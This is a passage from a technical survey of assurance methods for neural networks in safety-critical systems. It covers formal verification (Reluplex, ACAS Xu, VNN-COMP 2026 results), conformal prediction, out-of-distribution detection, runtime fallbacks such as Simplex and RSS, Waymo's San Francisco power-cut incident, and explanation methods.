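Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a function that many networks apply at each neuron. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the pattern of positive and zero neurons were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to check. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

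### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 3.

Bound propagation computes the range of each quantity, layer by layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for both neurons reaching 2 at once. That can't happen, since whenever one is positive the other is zero.

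Branch-and-bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. The bound is exact, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give y = 2. The same input would be a counterexample to a stricter claim, such as y ≤ 1.5.

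On a real network, the verifier keeps a list of unproven cases. It computes bounds for each one, removes those where the bounds prove the claim, and splits the others again. Most tools also search directly for counterexamples, since finding one disproves the claim and ends the work.

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Instead of a constant, a verifier can use a straight line as the upper limit for each neuron. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Applied to both neurons, this gives

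y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 1 = 2.

The inputs cancel, which gives the true maximum without any splitting. In deeper networks the lines fit less well and the errors add up, so verifiers still have to split.

Verifiers can also split the inputs. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the simple interval bound from 4 to 3 in each half, which is just enough to prove the claim. This works well for a network with five inputs, but an image has thousands, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

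### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them when to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

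Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault between the simulated points. Each network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by letting a neuron temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing it. Reluplex splits on a neuron, treating its active and inactive cases separately, only after five repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the neurons' values often determined which of the rest were active.

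Reluplex solved each of eight simple problems within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within four hours. Katz and colleagues then checked ten harder properties. In about eight hours total, they proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in a defined range of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property took 110 hours to check for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

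One property was false for 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks sometimes broke this rule because they tend to repeat their previous advice. On reflection, the researchers judged that behaviour acceptable, so verification had exposed a mistake in the requirement.

The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advice and manoeuvres. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a later analysis, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), which worked backwards through the combined behaviour of aircraft and network to reach the result in its title.

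### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, many of them in about two seconds. The 186 include every problem on which Reluplex had run out of time.

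The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results varied widely between benchmarks.

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (13,000 parameters) | Correct advice over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
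| Sentence classifier (4,000) | Same class for every point in a region around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier (138 million) | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (2.5 to 3.8 million) | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
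| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Same label after small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers (about 70,000) | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million) | Same label after pixel changes of several sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 94 percent figure is a poor guide to how many practical problems verifiers can solve. Nearly a third of the problems came from the sentence classifier, and without them the share falls to 91 percent. Some designers also removed the easy cases, which lowers the share. The average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds for the sentence classifier to 20 minutes for VGG-16, and verifiers would probably settle some of the open cases with more time.

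How hard a property is to prove depends less on the network's size than on how many neurons could be either positive or zero within the input set, and on how well straight lines fit the network's other functions. The winner solved every problem on the largest network but failed on more than a third of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The complete result on VGG-16 is progress on one of the obstacles they listed. Their general judgement still looks right, though, because the competition's object detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

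Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate, and a proof that a detector's answers are stable is of little use if many of them are wrong. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for only 66.0 percent under changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

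Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. The fourth-placed tool had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. ACT, the tenth-placed tool, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so the scores are weak evidence for or against ACT's result.

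Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

### The specification problem

Nobody can formally specify the claim that a car's detector never misses a pedestrian, so faster verifiers would not help to prove it. The set X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian and no others. Engineers can try to define a pedestrian by parts, such as a head, torso, arms and legs, but as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes, each part then needs a definition in terms of pixels, and those definitions don't exist either. If engineers had a formula that picked out exactly the right images,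 they could use it as the detector instead of a neural network.

The set of realistic inputs has no precise mathematical definition in most cases, so specifications usually approximate it with a small region around each of many known images (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The proof then shows that an image's label stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε.

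These regions contain a huge number of nearly identical images. In the transformer benchmark, each image has 3,072 colour values, and each value may move by one brightness step in either direction. That allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images, far more than anyone could test, but they would all look the same to a person. A pedestrian taking one step changes the picture much more. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs of this kind are useful against deliberate tampering with pixels, but they provide very little assurance about fog or a person in an unusual posture.

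The problem mostly disappears when the inputs are a few physical quantities, because "closer than a kilometre and approaching" is already a mathematical condition. Proofs are therefore most useful for small controllers and predictors. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses a network from Collins Aerospace that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, and seven tools solved all 62 of its problems. Another covers the stability of a neural controller for a simplified model of a small drone, and the two leading tools settled all 80 of its problems.

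### Proofs over a model of the camera

Several groups have tried to give "pedestrian" a formal meaning by adding another model to the proof. *CAMUS* (2019) proposed including the image simulator, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws from its pedestrian parameters. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, trained an extra component to recognise the relevant inputs and applied it to an Audi network that steers from camera images. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that regulators could supply reference networks that define such concepts. Each proof depends on the accuracy of the added model, which may itself be a trained network with errors.

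The 2026 competition included a similar test. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that the two distances agree for every input in a small range. The combined network has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for variation in the scene. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. Proofs in this test cover changes that a driver would recognise, but only in generated pictures.

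Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, extended this idea to the closed control loop, in which the camera image determines the car's action and the action changes what the camera sees next. They trained a network to generate the camera image from the physical state, such as the car's distance and speed, and put it in place of the camera. The proof then proceeds in steps:

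1. Start with a small range of distances and speeds.
2. Compute the range of every pixel in the generated image.
3. Compute the range of braking commands that the controller could give.
4. Compute the range of distances and speeds at the next moment, and repeat.

In a simulated braking test, the car had to stop within a set distance of the vehicle ahead without hitting it. The method certifies a starting range as safe if every computed range meets these conditions and unsafe if every one breaks them. Otherwise, it splits the starting range and tries again. For a simulated cart balancing a pole, a better choice of where to split reduced the undecided share of starting conditions from 21.9 to 8.2 percent under the same limit on computation.

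Earlier camera models included random inputs to vary the picture. Geng and colleagues removed these inputs because they have no physical meaning and make the computed ranges very wide. This made their ranges for the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But their model produces exactly one image for each physical state, while a real camera at the same distance and speed may face low sun, rain or a dirty lens. Their training also keeps the *average* difference between the controller's responses to real and generated images small. Extending the proof to a real car would require a limit on the *largest* difference, which no finite set of sample images can provide.

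### What a proof adds to a safety argument

A proof does not produce a failure rate, but it can limit one. If the proven property rules out dangerous failures for every input in X, then

probability of failure ≤ probability that the input lies outside X.

Suppose a controller receives an input outside the proven range once in 10,000 uses. The proof then limits its failure probability to one in 10,000, and engineers need operating data only to establish how often inputs fall outside the range. They can also add a runtime check that triggers a fallback in those cases. For a camera network with proofs around a few thousand test images, almost every new image falls outside the regions the proofs cover, so the limit is close to 1 and has no practical use.

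Proofs also suit components that change often. A software update weakens the evidence from earlier road miles, but engineers can rerun the verifier on the retrained network, which takes minutes for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. Any counterexample the verifier finds gives developers a specific failure to examine.

A proof does not test its own assumptions. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is provably right for that distance but wrong for the real one. A closed-loop proof also assumes that its equations describe how the vehicle moves. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar. Engineers verified parts of its control loop and the networks that interpret its sonar images. Because ocean currents are only partly predictable, they combined these results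 with simulation, runtime monitoring and a structured safety argument. At present, it seems right to let proofs replace some of the testing of a component, but engineers still have to test everything the proofs assume.

### From the verified model to the deployed hardware

A correct proof may still apply to a slightly different network from the one in the vehicle. Verifiers usually model the network using exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In one common number format, with rounding down, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about the exact model need not hold for the network as a particular computer runs it, and that all the verifiers they tested had this weakness.

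For an ordinary network, rounding probably matters only when two outputs are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues encountered such cases in the competition, where a counterexample close to the limit could be valid on one machine and invalid on another. They fixed the software version and treated output discrepancies of up to 0.0001 as a separate category. Larger differences can arise when engineers compress a network to fit on a vehicle's hardware. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the EU's aviation regulator and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees are not lost between the development computer and the aircraft.

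One remedy is to verify the compressed network instead of the original. Another is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, which requires a known limit on that error. Szász and colleagues suggest obtaining this limit by using fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point.

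## Monitoring and fallback during operation

Even a well-tested component with some proven properties will sometimes be wrong in use. The whole system can still be safe if another part notices the trouble and responds in time. Engineers call the part that watches a runtime monitor. The safe response it triggers, such as stopping the car or passing a scan to a doctor, is a fallback. If a component makes e dangerous errors per hour, the monitor catches a fraction c of them, and the fallback fails in a fraction f of the cases it receives, then

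harmful failures per hour = e × (1 − c + c × f).

Suppose the component makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, the monitor catches 99 percent of such errors, and the fallback fails 1 percent of the times it is needed. The system then does harm about once in 500,000 hours. A monitor that catches 99.99 percent improves this only to about once in a million hours, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from fallback failures.

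The National Academies caution that added safeguards may not fully make up for a model that has degraded or cannot recognise something. The safeguards' effectiveness depends on what the monitor can observe.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest thing to monitor is the component's own confidence, but a network that reports 99 percent confidence may be right much less often than that. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a version called split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model. For a program that diagnoses skin lesions, the steps are as follows:

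1. Set aside some labelled cases that played no part in training, for example 999 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 999 cases and a target of 1 percent, that is 0.99 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.
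4. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and keep every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.97, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 3 percent. If the model assigns 90 percent to a mole, 8 percent to melanoma and 2 percent to everything else, the set is "mole or melanoma", and the system can pass the case to a doctor.

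The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee follows from ranking the 999 calibration scores together with the score of the new patient's true diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places. It falls within the threshold if it holds one of the lowest 990, which has a probability of 990/1,000, or 99 percent. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, although a bad model's sets will be so large that they are useless. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) on the probability that the score falls within the threshold, which is 99.1 percent here, so the sets are not needlessly cautious overall.

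The 99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 cases, the long-run miss rate will usually lie between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The method also needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, because otherwise the required position lies beyond the end of the list. A 1 percent target needs 99 cases, but a target of one in a billion would need 999,999,999. Conformal prediction therefore can't show that a component meets an aviation target, and is more useful for deciding when to trigger a fallback.

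### An average over patients and streets

The ranking argument assumes that the new patient is drawn at random from the whole population, so it gives no guarantee for any particular patient. A 99 percent guarantee can hold even if the sets miss the true diagnosis of every patient in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, provided that they never miss anyone else's. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could meet the target across a city of 100 equally busy streets and fail every time on one of them.

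*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each patient without further assumptions. When patients differ in many measurements, the calibration data contain nobody exactly like the next patient, and people with that exact combination of age, history and symptoms could have different outcomes from similar patients. For numerical predictions, guaranteeing coverage for each patient would require ranges of infinite average width. A weaker aim is 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The paper proves that no method can achieve this with ranges much narrower than those needed for 99.5 percent coverage overall.

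Engineers can do better for groups they name in advance by giving each group its own threshold, but this takes enough data from each group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of biological and cognitive measurements in Alzheimer's disease. Standard methods gave high-risk patients coverage below the target in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and target, although coverage over all patients was on target. In one of the two cohorts, with a target of 95 percent, a single threshold for everyone covered 87.5 percent of visits by the most impaired patients. A separate threshold for those patients covered only 72.5 percent, because there were too few of them for calibration. A method that combined separate thresholds with pooled data reached 95 percent, with ranges about 45 percent wider than those from the single threshold. These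 figures rest on only 40 visits, but the direction fits the theory, since a group with 10 calibration patients can't get more than 10/11 coverage, or 91 percent, from their scores alone.

### When the population changes

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a patient from a new population is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the old ranking. The sets' miss rate depends on the mix of common and rare cases, so a threshold that meets a 1 percent target at one hospital may not meet it at another.

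Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, demonstrated this on tissue images. They trained networks on images from three clinics, and the guarantee held on new images from those clinics. It failed on images from two other clinics, and on images from the original three when the researchers changed the proportion showing tumours. In a separate test on skin lesions, the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis more often than guaranteed for harmless moles and less often for melanomas, whereas a doctor would want melanomas covered more reliably.

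Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but someone had to label those images first. If only the mix of cases has changed, and engineers know the new mix, they can instead give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) extends this approach to unknown mixes. The National Academies point out that a car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk observes the true path within seconds, so it can adjust its calibration while driving. A system that reads scans may have to wait weeks for biopsy results before it can do the same.

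### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A conformal set can contain only answers that the model was trained to give. A program trained on seven skin conditions will never include an eighth, so a separate detector has to flag images that show none of the seven. Some detectors flag an image when even the model's most probable answer has a low probability. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the image lies from those of the training images.

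Researchers usually measure such a detector by the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent. On *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a public benchmark, the best methods that needed no retraining scored about 96 percent with an ImageNet classifier when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 78 percent when the images showed new objects that resembled known ones. The lower score matters more for driving, because an unfamiliar vehicle still looks much like other vehicles. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod et al., 2025) tested 24 methods on medical images and found that conclusions from benchmarks of everyday images did not transfer.

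Even a detector that does well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, a detector might catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5 percent of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 images it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flag 4,995 familiar ones, so 98 percent of its alarms would be false. A hospital could accept this, since a doctor would read an extra 5 percent of scans. In a car whose camera delivers ten images a second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, and the car can't brake for each one. Engineers would have to make the car wait for several alarms in a row, which delays its response, or respond more mildly, for example by slowing down.

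Some changes are visible only across many inputs. After a hospital adjusts its scanner, the average brightness of a thousand scans may shift even though no single scan looks odd. A monitor can compare each week's inputs with the calibration data and warn the staff. This is useful because a model can get worse while every ordinary measure of the computer's health stays normal, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) notes. The paper reviewed 44 studies of how to monitor and audit models in use and found that many proposed a design or a prototype, while fewer tested one under realistic operating conditions. So there is better evidence about how these detectors score on benchmarks than about how many accidents or misdiagnoses they prevent.

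### Checking the proposed action

A monitor can also ignore how the component reached its decision and check whether the resulting action is safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of such checks for driving. The best known gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

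or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case at each step. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. For a response time ρ, the following car does not react and even accelerates, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The first three terms add up to the distance that the following car covers, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

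With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A response time of one second raises it to about 57 metres, and worn tyres that reduce b to 3 raise it to about 59. If the front car hits a wall, it stops faster than any brakes would allow, and the following car would need 65 metres. Engineers could choose values that cover this case, but other drivers would keep moving into the larger gap. Choosing the values therefore means deciding how much risk to tolerate, though a regulator can examine that decision because it is written down.

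The rule follows from its assumptions and the equations of motion, so engineers can prove it and implement it in a few lines of conventional code. However, the monitor needs the distance and speed of the car in front, so it cannot apply the rule if the perception system has missed that car.

### A simple controller in reserve

A system that rejects an action needs another to take in its place. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller runs the system most of the time. A small piece of switching logic hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which backs up its newer flight control laws with a set based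 on those of the older 747.

The timing of the switch matters most. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop. If the switching logic checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the logic has to take control while at least 52 metres remain. Until then, the complex controller can take any action, because the car can still stop.

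This arrangement greatly reduces the evidence needed about the complex controller. A neural network could propose the steering and braking, while the safety argument relies on the switching logic and the brakes. It works less well for perception, because nobody has a simple, verified pedestrian detector to use as a fallback. The nearest substitute is probably a lidar or radar check for anything solid ahead, which doesn't need to identify the object but may stop the car for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. Simplex also requires a safe action that is always available, which is harder to provide for an aircraft, because it has to keep flying, than for a car, which can usually stop.

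### Two detectors and their shared causes

For perception, engineers mostly rely on redundancy. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either of them sees somebody. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Suppose two detectors each miss one in 1,000 encounters, and a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both miss, such as low sun. The shared cause then produces a joint miss in one of every 10,000 encounters. The other misses coincide by chance less than once in a million encounters, so the total rate of joint misses is about 1 in 9,900. This is about 100 times the rate expected if the detectors failed independently.

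A third detector with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 1 in 10,000. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would improve it to about 1 in 90,000, so making the detectors more different from each other helps much more than adding more of them. Using different sensors helps with low sun, but it helps less if the same team chose the training data for both, because a gap such as the missing wheelchair users would then affect both networks.

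Engineers can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same encounters and counting the joint misses. But by the rule of three, they would need three million encounters without a joint miss to support a claim that the joint miss rate is at most one in a million. Redundancy also adds false alarms. If each detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 percent of scenes, a car that brakes when either detector reports one will brake needlessly in up to 2 percent.

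### The San Francisco power cut

Fallbacks can share causes of failure too. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

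Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing with California's utilities regulator. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account, which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in their way | SFMTA |
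| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that in over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

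Remote assistance was a reasonable fallback for a single confused car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is plenty if cars need help at unrelated times. The power cut made hundreds of them need it at once. A queue of this kind can grow very quickly once demand passes capacity. If staff could answer 60 requests a minute and the cars sent 70, then after 12 minutes 120 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait two minutes. (These rates are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones.)

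Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but waiting in a traffic lane for an answer was part of the cars' design. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* questions whether such a pause should count as a safe fallback. He says that a car that stops in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably still depends on human help and belongs in a lower category of automation. He also notes that some of the stalled cars blocked each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A total loss of communications would have been worse, because no car could have received help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut did knock out some cellular networks.

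Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. These changes should work for power cuts, but they rely more on the car's own decisions at each junction, and they don't help when something else affects many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A more general remedy would be a fallback that needs no outside help, such as pulling over and parking, with remote staff helping only the cars that can't do this.

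### Deferral to a doctor

In medicine, the usual fallback is to pass a case to a doctor. If a program decides alone whenever its conformal set contains a single diagnosis and defers the rest, the guarantee does not cover the decisions it makes alone. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses between two diagnoses with a 90 percent guarantee. It could meet the guarantee by giving a single correct answer in 80 percent of cases, a single wrong answer in 10 percent and both diagnoses in the remaining 10 percent. It could also meet it by giving both diagnoses in 90 percent of cases and a single wrong answer in the other 10 percent, in which case every decision it made alone would be wrong.

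They recommend selective classification instead. Engineers choose a confidence level above which the program may decide alone, and use calibration cases to show, with a stated probability, that its accuracy on cases above that level meets a target. As the program defers more cases, the accuracy they can guarantee tends to rise at first, then falls when too few calibration cases remain above the confidence level to support a strong claim. In the tests on tissue images, 10,000 calibration cases supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases.

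The safety of the combined system also depends on how well the doctor does on the deferred cases:

total error rate = (share kept × program's error rate on it) + (share deferred × doctor's error rate on it).

Suppose a program keeps 80 percent of scans, errs on 1 percent of those, and defers the rest to a doctor who normally errs on 4 percent of all scans. The deferred scans are the difficult ones. If the doctor errs on 10 percent of them, the overall error rate is 2.8 percent, compared with the 1.6 percent calculated from the doctor's normal rate. A trial therefore has to measure doctors on the cases that the program sends them.

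A hospital can run short of doctors' time in the same way that Waymo can run short of remote staff. A department that expects 100 deferred scans a day may suddenly get 400 if a new scanner makes every image look slightly unfamiliar to the program. A patient with a bleed in the brain can't wait until the next morning for a doctor to read the scan. The hospital can limit the damage by setting a deferral rate at which it switches the program off and returns to ordinary reading, provided it still employs enough radiologists to do so.

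## How explanations of a model are produced and tested

When a program passes a scan to a doctor or a car fails to brake, somebody will want to know why the model gave that output. Most explanations are post-hoc, produced by a separate method after training. A few kinds of model are simple enough for people to read directly. In both cases, the main question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes. An unfaithful explanation can be very convincing. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that post-hoc explanations, especially those that mimic human reasoning, can create a false sense of understanding.

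### Heat maps and Shapley values

A gradient heat map starts from a trained network, one image and one output, such as the score for "tumour". For each pixel, a program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the simplest case, a model with two inputs:

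f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Here the explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), and it holds for every input. In a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the tumour score rises with the brightness of a spot up to some level and then stays flat. A very bright spot can be the whole reason for a high score and still have a gradient of zero. The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over a series of images that fade in from a blank one.

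Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over every set S of the other features. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives the patient's real values for the features in S and typical values for the rest. The fraction makes the result an average over every order in which the features could be added. With two features, the formula shrinks to

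φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk of death for a typical patient. For a particular patient, it predicts 16 percent if it receives only the real age, 14 percent if it receives only the real temperature, and 30 percent if it receives both. Age adds 6 points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 11 points. Temperature adds 4 or 14 points, so its share is 9. Together, the two shares account for the whole difference of 20 points.

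With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets of features, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of those sets. Substituting typical values is a bigger worry because it can produce patients who don't exist, such as a pregnant 85-year-old, and the model's output for such a patient may be meaningless.

### Counterfactuals, concepts and internal features

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For a patient record, a program might search for the smallest such change and report that the risk class would have been "low" at a respiration rate below 28. For a camera image, engineers can remove an object and run the model again. Panda and Maia (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed detected objects one at a time from a car's front-camera images, filled the gaps with generated background, and measured how the planned path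 changed. This method can make important objects look unimportant. If a pedestrian and a red light are each enough to stop the car, removing only one of them doesn't change the planned path.

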